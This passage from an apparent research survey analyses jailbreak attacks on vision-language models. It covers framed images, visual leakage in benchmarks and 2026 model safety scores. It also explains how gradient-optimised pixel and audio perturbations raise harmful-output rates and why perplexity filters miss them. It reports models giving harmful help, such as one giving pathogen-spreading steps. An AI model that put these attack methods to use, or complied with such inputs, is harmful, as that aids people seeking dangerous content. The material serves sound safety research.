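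The size of the fall is also uncertain. In a later test in the same paper, on 772 of the same divided requests, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 29.15%. The samples overlap too heavily for chance to explain the difference from the earlier rates, so something about the measurement must have changed. With the later figures, the average fall for the open models would be nearer 19 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate would hardly change. Qwen2.5-VL, however, refused less often in the later test than in the earlier one, at 36.53%.

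Refusals can fall without an equal rise in harmful answers. In that later test, the safety classifier Llama Guard judged 86.01% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses harmless, more than twice the model's refusal rate.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures either. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the key phrase is written below a picture, and dividing the question also changes its typed wording. They cite earlier work in which adding a blank image to a harmful typed question could get a model to answer it, so part of the fall may be unrelated to what the image shows.

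### Visual leakage

*VLSBench* (2024) argues that many benchmarks combining images with text have visual leakage, meaning that the typed question already reveals the danger in the picture. For instance, a question might name an illegal drug and come with a photograph of the same drug. A model can refuse this without using the photograph, so its refusal is not evidence of how it handles pictures. The paper uses leakage to explain why models whose safety training used only text scored about as well on these benchmarks as models trained on images and text together.

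The benchmark that accompanies this objection has about 2,200 image-text pairs in which the text doesn't reveal the risk. It was difficult for LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o. Safety training on text alone was effective enough for tests where the text reveals the risk, but training on both images and text worked better for tests where it doesn't.

Leakage mainly undermines good scores. A model that refuses nearly everything on a leaky benchmark may only be applying what it learned from text, so its score could overstate its safety when the harm appears only in the picture. A high attack success rate on such a benchmark is, if anything, more worrying, because the model complied even though the text revealed the harm. In the pilot for MM-SafetyBench, for example, the questions leaked completely, and photographs of the subject still made harmful answers more common.

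The main MM-SafetyBench questions reveal much less of the harm in their typed text, since the researchers removed the key phrase, but some still hint at it. Zhang and colleagues print one in which the image names the activity but the typed text still mentions its aim of making someone feel unwelcome. Writing inside the image causes a similar problem, because the model can read the phrase and ignore the picture above it. A strict test of framed images would have to keep the harm out of both the typed text and any writing in the image.

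Leakage is therefore a matter of degree. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on a benchmark that labels how well hidden the risk is in each modality, the type of risk, and the severity of the harm. With these labels, researchers can check whether a model refuses the same kind of harm less often when only the image reveals it.

### Five models in January 2026

More recent models do better on these tests, though unevenly. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models on seven benchmarks. Besides MM-SafetyBench, three are especially relevant here. SIUO pairs harmless text with a harmless image that together lead to an unsafe answer, and MIS spreads the danger across several images. VLJailbreakBench consists of text and images that other models optimised over several turns to get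 unsafe answers. The scores are safe rates, the share of responses that the classifier Qwen3Guard judged to be refusals or otherwise harmless.

| Model | SIUO | MIS | MM-SafetyBench | VLJailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.01% | 90.20% | 94.84% | 98.54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 98.17% | 74.51% | 89.94% | 60.57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.06% | 80.16% | 90.38% | 61.61% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 94.61% | 67.06% | 78.75% | 41.72% |
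| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.43% | 65.10% | 85.32% | 45.65% |

On MM-SafetyBench, even the weakest of these models gave safe responses 78.75% of the time, while LLaVA-1.5 had given harmful responses to most requests with writing in the image. The two results come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable. The benchmark had also been public for two years, and developers may have trained their models on similar examples. Every model except GPT-5.2 scored low on VLJailbreakBench, which suggests that some of the improvement is specific to familiar attacks.

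The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's safe rate of 90.38% on MM-SafetyBench and Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate of 46.91% in the matched comparison may reflect differences in both the models and the measures. A harmless answer counts as safe but not as a refusal, and the full benchmark includes questions on politics and professional advice, many of which a model can answer safely.

The models score highly on SIUO, and Ma, Wang and colleagues conclude that they handle unsafe combinations of harmless parts comparatively well. But the scores may overstate the models' safety because the judge, Qwen3Guard, processes only text. It could pass an answer that is dangerous because of what the photograph shows, such as cheerful advice about a picnic when the photograph shows a railway track.

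The models did worse on MIS, which requires them to combine several images. In one failure, without any jailbreak template in the request, Doubao 1.8 inferred from two pictures that the user was asking how to spread a pathogen and gave procedural steps. The typed text named neither the pathogen nor the means of spreading it.

Text attacks still succeeded more often than image attacks. GPT-5.2's safe rate averaged 97.24% against image attacks but only 54.26% against text attacks, and the other four models also did worse against text. The image attacks came from fixed collections, whereas some of the text attacks adapted to the model's answers over several turns, so the gap doesn't show that images are safer. It does suggest that an image isn't always the easiest way past a model's refusals.

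### Whether a stable character could resist

The unrefused answers suggest that when a model fails to refuse a framed request, it has often recognised what the image shows but misjudged the request. A model that gives relevant help with the hidden activity has combined the image and the text by the time it answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL began by naming the activity in the image, which was installing hidden cameras in private spaces. It then gave instructions, even though it had just written out the missing phrase itself. When another divided request concerned a threatening message, the same model noted that writing one was a serious and illegal act, so it could evidently judge an assembled request but didn't do so reliably.

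This fits the weak-signal hypothesis better than the form hypothesis. So do the overall results for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, which still refused about half of the divided requests. LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate of 0.62% would support the form hypothesis, but the later figure of 25.39% makes that support doubtful.

Timing may be part of the problem. The typed part of a framed request looks like an ordinary question about a picture, so a model can begin to answer before it considers the whole request. To resist, its character would have to shape its response whenever the meaning becomes clear, even midway through an answer. Image input does not seem to prevent this, and GPT-5.2 resisted most of the attacks in the January tests. Ma, Wang and colleagues think that its safety works at the level of meaning and reasoning, but they measured only its outputs, so training on similar attacks or a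 separate filter could also explain the result.

When a picture supplies a role, the model may understand the request, and the difficulty is instead whether it still follows the Assistant's values while playing the part. An actor can play a poisoner without teaching the audience to make poison. Similarly, a model with a stable character could speak as the villain and withhold harmful instructions, whether the villain came from a drawing or a typed description.

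## Images optimised pixel by pixel: the 2023 experiments

A computer search can alter an image's pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person but change how a model answers. By 2023, researchers had known for about a decade that such changes can make an image classifier name the wrong object. That year, several groups tried the technique on vision-language models.

### How the search works

A digital image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The encoder, the projector and the language model together compute the probability of each possible next token from these numbers. Someone with the model's weights can work backwards through this computation to get the gradient of a chosen output's probability with respect to every number in the image.

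The search needs a starting picture x and some texts y₁ to yₘ that the attacker wants the model to produce. It then looks for an altered picture x′ that makes those texts as likely as possible:

minimise L(x′) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′), subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

Here p(yᵢ | x′) is the probability of the model producing the text yᵢ when given x′, and the sum runs over all m texts. L, the loss, falls as the texts become more likely. The index j runs over all the colour values in the picture, and ε is the most that any one of them may change. At each step, the program moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and pulls back any value that exceeds the bound. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

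Under a bound (ε) of 16/255, no colour value changes by more than 16 of the 255 levels, so a photograph of a panda still looks like a panda. The bound matters most when an attacker hides the perturbation in a picture that someone else will upload. A user who wants to jailbreak an assistant doesn't need to hide the change, so in that case researchers mainly use ε to measure how small a change is enough.

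### Weak attacks on text and strong ones on images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested text attacks. They took harmless conversations, used a search algorithm to choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message, and counted a success if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The better of two search methods, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an early model with no safety training, and 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse. It succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some safety training.

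The low success rate on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the search methods were too weak to find strings that would have worked. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the methods on cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find cases where some string makes GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely output, then ran the search methods on those cases. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. Because the methods missed most of the solutions known to exist, their low success rate on Vicuna was little evidence that the model was safe.

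The same team then attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 through images, and succeeded every time. They did not tightly limit how much each image could change, but they measured its distance from its starting point and found that small changes were enough. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, with an average distance of 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. The team calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, although the other models' averages are about three to five times as large.

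The 100% success rate shows precise control over a model's words more than a general willingness to do harm. Each image was optimised to produce one particular response, and the test only checked whether the toxic phrase appeared in the output. In the text experiments, Vicuna once swore at the user and immediately said it was joking, which the test would count as a success. A few examples did show a model helping with a harmful request. In one, a model that had refused to explain how to get away with murder complied when an optimised image accompanied the question, though its advice was poor.

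Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that made safety-trained models produce harmful output. Some sequences of image vectors already did this, and the existing text searches were known to be weak. They were right to call the idea a conjecture, because a harmful sequence of image vectors need not have any counterpart in text.

### One image for many requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a single image could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even ones not used to make the image. They optimised the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. None of these sentences answered a harmful request. They then tested the image with 40 harmful instructions on a version of MiniGPT-4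 built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged them by hand. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| What accompanied the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
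| Optimised image, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The rise in the violence column is the most surprising, since the 66 sentences gave no instructions for murder or arson. But MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to about half of the requests about violence and disinformation with an ordinary image. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a category of only three instructions, in which case the apparent drop from 73.3% to 53.3% would be a difference of six answers out of 30.

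The version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat is a better test of the attack's power because Llama 2 Chat had much stronger safety training. Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and scored the outputs with an automatic classifier. The share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% with an ordinary image to 30.3% with an optimised image bounded at 16/255 and 52.3% at 32/255. MiniGPT-4 went from 34.8% to 53.6% at 16/255 and 67.2% at 64/255. InstructBLIP, another model built on Vicuna, went from 34.2% to 61.3% at 16/255.

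These figures measure toxic language, which is close to what the 66 sentences contained, so they are weaker evidence of how widely the effect spreads. Another test on MiniGPT-4 used 1,000 requests that people had written earlier to provoke harmful answers from a different model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of the answers with an ordinary image and between 20.7% and 24.7% with the optimised ones. Harassment rose most, from 5.1% to as much as 17.5%, while sexual content hardly changed. The optimised images made harmful answers more common overall, especially the kinds that resembled the sentences used to create the images.

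### The comparison with text

Many researchers expected images to be easier to attack than text, because a search can adjust a pixel value by a tiny amount but has to swap one whole token for another. Qi and colleagues tested this on MiniGPT-4. The model turns an image into 32 vectors, so they gave the text attack 32 tokens, which didn't have to look natural. Both attacks used the same loss function and the same 66 sentences. The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search, but still ended with a higher loss than the image whose pixels could change by at most 16/255, the most tightly restricted of the four images.

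The harmful-output rates are less one-sided than the losses. The text attack was more effective than the 16/255 image on disinformation and slightly less effective on identity attacks. On the toxicity test the two were about equal, at 54.8% for the text and 53.6% for the image. The text attack failed mainly on violence and crime, where it produced fewer harmful answers than an ordinary image did. The percentages in the table fit categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions. If those counts are right, the overall rate was about 40% with an ordinary image, 46% with the text and 67% with the 16/255 image.

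Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees the advantage of images, and that better methods of searching over text might narrow the gap.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) improved on AutoPrompt, the search that Qi and colleagues had used. The improvement came mainly from considering replacements at every position in the string instead of one position at a time. Carlini co-wrote the paper, which largely confirmed his group's conjecture.

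| Goal of the text attack | Model | AutoPrompt | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce an exact harmful string | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Make the model produce an exact harmful string | Llama 2 7B Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Get answers to new harmful requests with one suffix | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| Get answers to new harmful requests with one suffix | Llama 2 7B Chat | 35% | 84% |

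The third row casts some doubt on the earlier comparison. The old search method did as well as the new one on Vicuna, the model family that MiniGPT-4 uses, when its goal was to make the model begin by agreeing to the request. Qi and colleagues had instead tried to make the model produce derogatory sentences. Their text attack may therefore have been weak partly because of that goal, rather than entirely because searching over text is difficult. The two papers used different sizes of Vicuna and different requests, so their figures can't settle this.

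Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, repeated the comparison with the stronger text method, again with 32 tokens. They attacked a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The text drew harmful answers to 82% of 100 new requests, compared with 92% for images bounded at 8/255 or 16/255 and 4% for an unaltered photograph. Images bounded at 2/255 almost never worked. Unbounded images worked only 64% of the time, apparently because the search had found images that made the model begin by agreeing but not give the answer.

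The gap between image and text attacks had therefore shrunk to ten requests in a hundred for jailbreaks, but it remained wide when the goal was to make the model answer any question with one particular sentence. Image attacks achieved this 99% of the time at 8/255, and text attacks 13.5%. These figures slightly understate how well the text attacks worked, since most of their failures contained the right sentence followed by some stray tokens.

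Text attacks also still required heavy computation and were easy to spot. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that the new method needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision, where a handful of gradient calculations can fool a classifier. They also tested a filter that blocks any prompt a language model finds very improbable. It caught nearly every attack string but also blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. When they made the search look for fluent strings that would pass the filter, the attack lost most of its effectiveness. An image bounded at 8/255 looks like an ordinary photograph, and a filter that reads only the typed prompt cannot detect it.

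### What a single image might change inside the model

An image that works on many unrelated requests must have a more general effect than a framed image, which supplies the missing details of a particular request. The model might read the requests differently, take on a different character, or recognise the harm as usual but not refuse.

If the image changed how the model read the request, the model would mistake a harmful request for a more innocent one. To test this, researchers could ask the model to restate the request, or check whether its internal signal of harm had dropped to the level of harmless requests. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports a similar effect with meaningful pictures, where replacing the harmful object with another one almost removed the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL 32B. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that their optimised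 images left the subject of the request clear, since a model that explains how to commit a murder has understood that the question is about murder. The model might still have misjudged the purpose, for instance by treating the request as fiction.

An image can also have the same effect as a typed instruction. Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA respond as if it had been told that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, 85% of the answers to 20 test questions fitted the false claim, and the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, the figure fell to 5%, or one question, although jailbreaks still succeeded 92% of the time under that limit. Getting a model to comply seems to require a much smaller change to the image than conveying a specific message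 to it.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the effect probably depended on the fine pattern of pixel values, with little contribution from the picture's visible content. When they added noise to an optimised image and had an image generator clean it up, the share of toxic outputs fell from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, close to the 34.8% for an ordinary image. This isn't true of every optimised image. Bailey and colleagues also searched for a patch that would work anywhere in a picture. The patch had to cover about half the picture to succeed, and recognisable text and objects began to appear in it.

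Qi and colleagues favoured an explanation something like a change of character. They compared their method to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising its input rather than its weights, and they described the image as tuning the model into a "malicious mode". The persona selection model would explain this in the same way as the effect of training on insecure code. A malicious character would write hateful sentences and would also help with a murder. But Marks and colleagues doubted that near-gibberish strings work this way, and the same doubt applies to pixel patterns.

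Showing that an image changed the model's character would require testing harmless questions too. A malicious character should also affect advice about a friend's illness or a quarrel at work, where there is nothing to refuse. Qi and colleagues tested only prompts that invite harm or toxicity. If the character had turned malicious, the model's activations should lie further from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and pushing them back should restore the refusals. This explanation fits the jailbreaks in *Image Hijacks* less well, because their target texts were agreeing first lines and contained no hatred. If those images changed the character at all, they may have made the assistant too obliging.

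The remaining possibility is that the model still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that language models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some text jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five families of models. In some layers, the directions that represent harmfulness and refusal differ so much that an input could weaken one signal and leave the other almost unchanged.

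Some evidence from vision-language models supports this too. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs occupy separate regions of a model's activations, and that jailbroken answers often include safety warnings. If the model had mistaken the request for a harmless one, there would be no reason for a warning. However, these findings come from openly harmful requests combined with images, and they don't show that a pixel perturbation works the same way.

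A direct test would give a model the same harmful request with the original panda and with the optimised one, and measure both signals each time. If the signal of harm stayed high while the refusal signal fell, and adding the refusal direction back made the model refuse again, suppression would be the best explanation. If both signals fell, a changed reading would be more likely. The 2023 experiments measured only losses and outputs. Their results may not have a single explanation, because the loss depends only on the words the model produces. The search will use whatever internal change makes those words more likely, so an image optimised for hateful sentences may work differently from one optimised for agreement.

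## Why continuous inputs favour the attacker

In the 2023 experiments, models were easier to attack through images than through text, though better searches over text soon narrowed the gap. Four features of continuous inputs could explain the difference. A search can follow gradients directly. It has far more values to adjust, and small changes to those values add up. The altered input can also put the language model into internal states that no ordinary sentence produces. Distinguishing these features is useful because a defence against one may not address the others.

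### Following the gradient

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker can use a single gradient calculation to find a helpful direction in which to change each one.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes two obstacles to doing the same with text. A token can only be swapped for another whole token, so a search can't simply follow the gradient. The size of a change is also hard to measure, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

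Guo and colleagues avoided the first obstacle by searching over probabilities for each token, which can change smoothly, and then drawing tokens from them. They tested this on text classifiers, including BERT, a language model trained here to sort news stories by topic. An earlier search that replaced words one at a time had cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, and the smooth search cut it to 2.5%. Attacks on image classifiers routinely reduce accuracy to zero. At least part of the attacker's advantage with continuous inputs therefore comes from the search method, and some of it can carry over to text.

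Discrete inputs are vulnerable too. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier that recognises mouse genes. They replaced about a tenth of the letters in each DNA sequence with alternatives that code for the same protein, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. On Yelp reviews, replacing about a tenth of the words with near-synonyms cut another classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. Their search used no gradients. They think the weakness arises because, with a large vocabulary and limited training data, some tokens appear more often with one label than another by chance.

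### Counting the choices

A bound of 16/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 16 levels, so it has 33 possible settings, or fewer if it starts near 0 or 255. Choosing one of 33 settings takes log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04 bits, where a bit is one choice between two options. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 14.97 bits, but an image has so many colour values that its total is much larger than that of a text prompt.

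| What the attacker can change | Number of values | Settings for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens of text | 32 | 32,000 | about 479 bits |
| A 224 by 224 colour image, bound of 16/255 | 150,528 | 33 | about 759,000 bits |
| The same image, bound of 2/255 | 150,528 | 5 | about 350,000 bits |
| Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second, each moving by at most one level | 160,000 | 3 | about 254,000 bits |

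With the larger bound, the image offers nearly 1,600 times as many bits as the text. Ten seconds of sound offers more than 500 times as many, even if each sample changes by at most the smallest step the file can record.

The ratio depends on limiting the text to 32 tokens. An attacker who typed about 50,700 tokens would have as many bits as the image provides. But that much gibberish would be as long as a short book and easy to spot, and the attacker would have to search for it token by token. The image needs no extra space and can still look like a photograph.

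### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how tiny changes could have a large effect. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the perturbation, the output is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most ε. To increase the output as much as possible, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, this adds εmn to the output. The total grows with n even though the limit on each change stays the same.

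Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size m and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the output typically moves by εm√n. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the output √n times as far, which is about 388 times for 150,528 values. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the ratio is about 310. This is why ordinary camera noise can have little effect on a model while a perturbation that looks no different to a person makes it fail.

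Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. To test this, they changed every pixel in an image by the same amount, in a single step, using the gradient to choose the direction that should increase the network's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with a step of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. A larger network misclassified a photograph after changes of about the smallest size an 8-bit image can record. If the networks had been highly nonlinear, a single straight step should have worked much less often.

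Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary signal w · x also grows with n. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the ratio between the perturbation's effect and the signal stays constant. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once on images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, which have about 51 times as many pixels. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation with a total length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

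They also built a classification task with no adversarial examples. Every image had noise in its left half, and its right half was either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so fooling it meant turning the right half grey and then the other colour, which a person would also see.

The objection does not affect the factor of 388, which compares two perturbations of the same image, but it does undermine the further claim that a large image must be fragile. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition that helps reconcile the two positions. A small perturbation can change a linear classifier's answer if |w · x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which means that the image lies close to the boundary between the two answers. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the signal grows along with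 the attacker's power. A photograph has many values that contribute little to its meaning, and an attacker can exploit any weight the network gives them.

Tanay and Griffin give a similar explanation. Real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The boundary can separate the classes correctly on this sheet but still tilt so that it runs close to the sheet elsewhere. Training on real images hardly penalises the tilt, because none of them lie off the sheet. On this view, having many values matters because they provide directions in which real images hardly vary.

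### States that no sentence produces

Image vectors need not match any word vector, so an attacker may be able to give the language model inputs unlike those covered by its safety training, which was mostly text. The model might still write fluently in response to these inputs but no longer refuse as it was trained to.

There is good evidence that image encoders, at least, respond strongly to inputs unlike anything in their training. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied CLIP, whose image encoder many vision-language models use. CLIP typically gives a photograph a similarity score of about 0.3 with a short caption that fits it, and gives random noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the score passed 0.6, about twice that of a typical photograph. The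 images they produced this way for captions like "a photo of a bedroom" all looked like noise to a person.

The researchers then estimated how many dimensions these images fill. Their main measure takes the variance λ of the images in each direction and computes

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure equals 1 if the images vary in only one direction, and n if they vary equally in n directions. Real photographs of a scene scored about 20. The noise-like images scored more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same result as a meaningful one. Images for ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, also scored more than 130,000. If the images that a network accepts as a bedroom fill nearly the whole space, then any picture will be close to some of them.

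These counts need careful interpretation because the samples must have inherited much of their variety from their starting points. Every search started from random noise, which already varies equally in all directions, and stopped as soon as it passed the threshold. The result still shows that an accepted image lies near almost any patch of noise, and Salvatore and colleagues report that distances measured from noise are a good guide to distances from real pictures. It doesn't show what happens next in the language model, where a vector that represents "bedroom" too strongly may or may not weaken a refusal.

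### Continuity or quantity

If the attacker's advantage came from continuity, each bit of a continuous input should be worth more than a bit of text. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested this without using images. He added a vector of any size to the activations of the first a tokens in a text, just after the model had turned the tokens into vectors. That is roughly where a vision-language model inserts its image vectors. The aim was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. For each a, he found t_max, the length of sequence at which half the attempts succeeded, and it followed a simple law:

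t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can control. To compare models, Fort converted both sides into bits. If each activation vector has d numbers of 16 bits and the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of input bits needed for each controlled output bit is

χ = 16d / (κ log₂ V)

The smallest Pythia model has vectors of 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits. One vector controlled 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits in total. That is 21.7 bits of vector for each bit of text controlled.

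| Model | Numbers in each vector (d) | Output tokens controlled by one vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows fortyfold. The law fits less well across families. Three models whose vectors all have 2,048 numbers have values of κ that differ by a factor of three.

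When one perturbation had to produce n different continuations of n different texts, the length it could control in each fell to κa/n. The distance between the perturbation and the target mattered less. In the smallest model, the perturbation lost no power with up to 100 ordinary tokens in between, and with 2,000 it still controlled about eight tokens.

Fort then attacked the smallest model by replacing tokens. Controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens, so the activation attack was about 200 times as powerful per token attacked. But an activation vector has about 525 times as many bits as a token. The token attack needed 8.3 input bits to control each output bit, and the activation attack needed 21.7. Text was therefore somewhat more powerful per bit, but Fort considered the two figures close enough to suggest that the number of bits the attacker controls is what matters.

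His explanation for the remaining difference complicates the idea that unfamiliar internal states help the attacker. He argues that the model used arbitrary activation vectors less efficiently than tokens because it had learned to respond to tokens and had never been given such vectors. These vectors gave the attacker many more options, but each bit had less effect.

The comparison used only one model, with 70 million parameters. Its token search was greedy, fixing each token in turn, so a better search might have needed fewer than 8.3 bits. None of the tests involved a refusal, and making a model agree to help is a much less specific goal than making it recite random tokens. At Fort's rate, 32 tokens of text would control only about four random output tokens, yet attack strings of about that length jailbreak models, presumably because an agreeable opening is already fairly likely.

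*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating continuity from quantity in an actual jailbreak. The researchers attacked Chameleon, a model trained on text and images from the start. Chameleon rounds each picture to 1,024 tokens from a fixed list, so the language model receives it in discrete form. The researchers optimised images using a smooth approximation in place of the rounding, then tested them with both the approximation and the real rounding. On 80 harmful requests, two versions of the attack succeeded 70.0% and 71.3% of the time with the approximation, and 0% and 47.5% of the time with the real rounding.

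The version that fell to 0% could use vectors that match no listed token, and its success evidently depended on them. This supports the idea that such vectors help an attacker, at least when the attacker can reach them. It's weaker evidence that rounding protects a model, because the researchers optimised these images for a path that the real model doesn't use. A search designed for the real path might do better.

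The comparison with text also depends on the rounding. An optimised text string succeeded 63.8% of the time, and the images beat it only with the smooth approximation. With the real rounding, 1,024 image tokens did worse than 20 text tokens, which is hard to explain if only the number of tokens matters. However, the researchers estimated that the text search needed two to three times as much computation as the image search, although it adjusted about a fiftieth as many tokens.

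The two advantages probably depend on each other. The amount of data in an input determines how much an attacker could control in principle, and continuity lets the attacker search the options efficiently. A long text also contains a lot of data, but current methods can't use it efficiently.

### Bits that an attacker can't use

The bit count is an upper limit and an unreliable measure of danger, because the number of distinct patterns is a poor guide to how far a perturbation can push the model. Reducing the bound from 16/255 to 2/255 still leaves 46% of the bits, because each value can take five settings instead of 33. At Fort's rate, those bits would control about a thousand output tokens. But in Bailey and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the same reduction turned a highly successful jailbreak into one that almost never worked. The linear argument explains this better, since it treats the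 effect on the output as proportional to ε, which fell eightfold. Fort's perturbations had no size limit, and he lists tests of limited ones as future work, so his law can't simply be applied to a photograph with a tight bound.

The encoder narrows the range further. MiniGPT-4 represents a whole picture with only 32 vectors, so many different pixel patterns must give nearly the same result. A linear projector like LLaVA's can't restore the lost variety, because if the encoder's vectors have k numbers each, the projected vectors fill at most k dimensions of the language model's space. An attacker who uses an image can therefore reach only some of the states that Fort could set directly.

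The same happens with sound. Qwen3-Omni condenses the 160,000 samples in ten seconds of sound into about 125 vectors. It first computes a spectrogram, which doesn't record exactly how the waves line up in time, so some changes to the samples barely affect the spectrogram.

Other losses happen before the encoder. If a service shrinks a picture from 448 by 448 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of four, three-quarters of the adjustable values disappear, and opposing changes within a block cancel out. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it with a microphone adds echo and background noise and loses very faint detail. This matters for a voice assistant in a room, but much less for a service that accepts uploaded files. An attacker who knows about the processing can look for coarser changes that survive it, but will have fewer values to adjust or need to make the changes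 more visible.

These losses don't remove the attacker's advantage. If 99% of the image's 759,000 bits were useless, the remaining 7,600 would still be about 16 times what 32 tokens provide. But because of the losses, an attack that works in a laboratory with exact pixel values may fail on a photograph of a screen.

### The defender's difficulty

Good judgement can help a model recognise that a story about a chemist is a pretext, or resist a villain's role or a misleading photograph. Improving that judgement doesn't obviously help against a pattern of small pixel changes, because the pattern contains nothing the model could accept or reject based on its values.

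The pattern also doesn't have to make the input improbable to the model. Rando and colleagues found that their text strings raised average perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the tokens lower probability, by 2.51. The optimised images lowered it by 1.14 to 1.21 compared with ordinary pictures, so a filter that blocks improbable inputs would not stop these image attacks.

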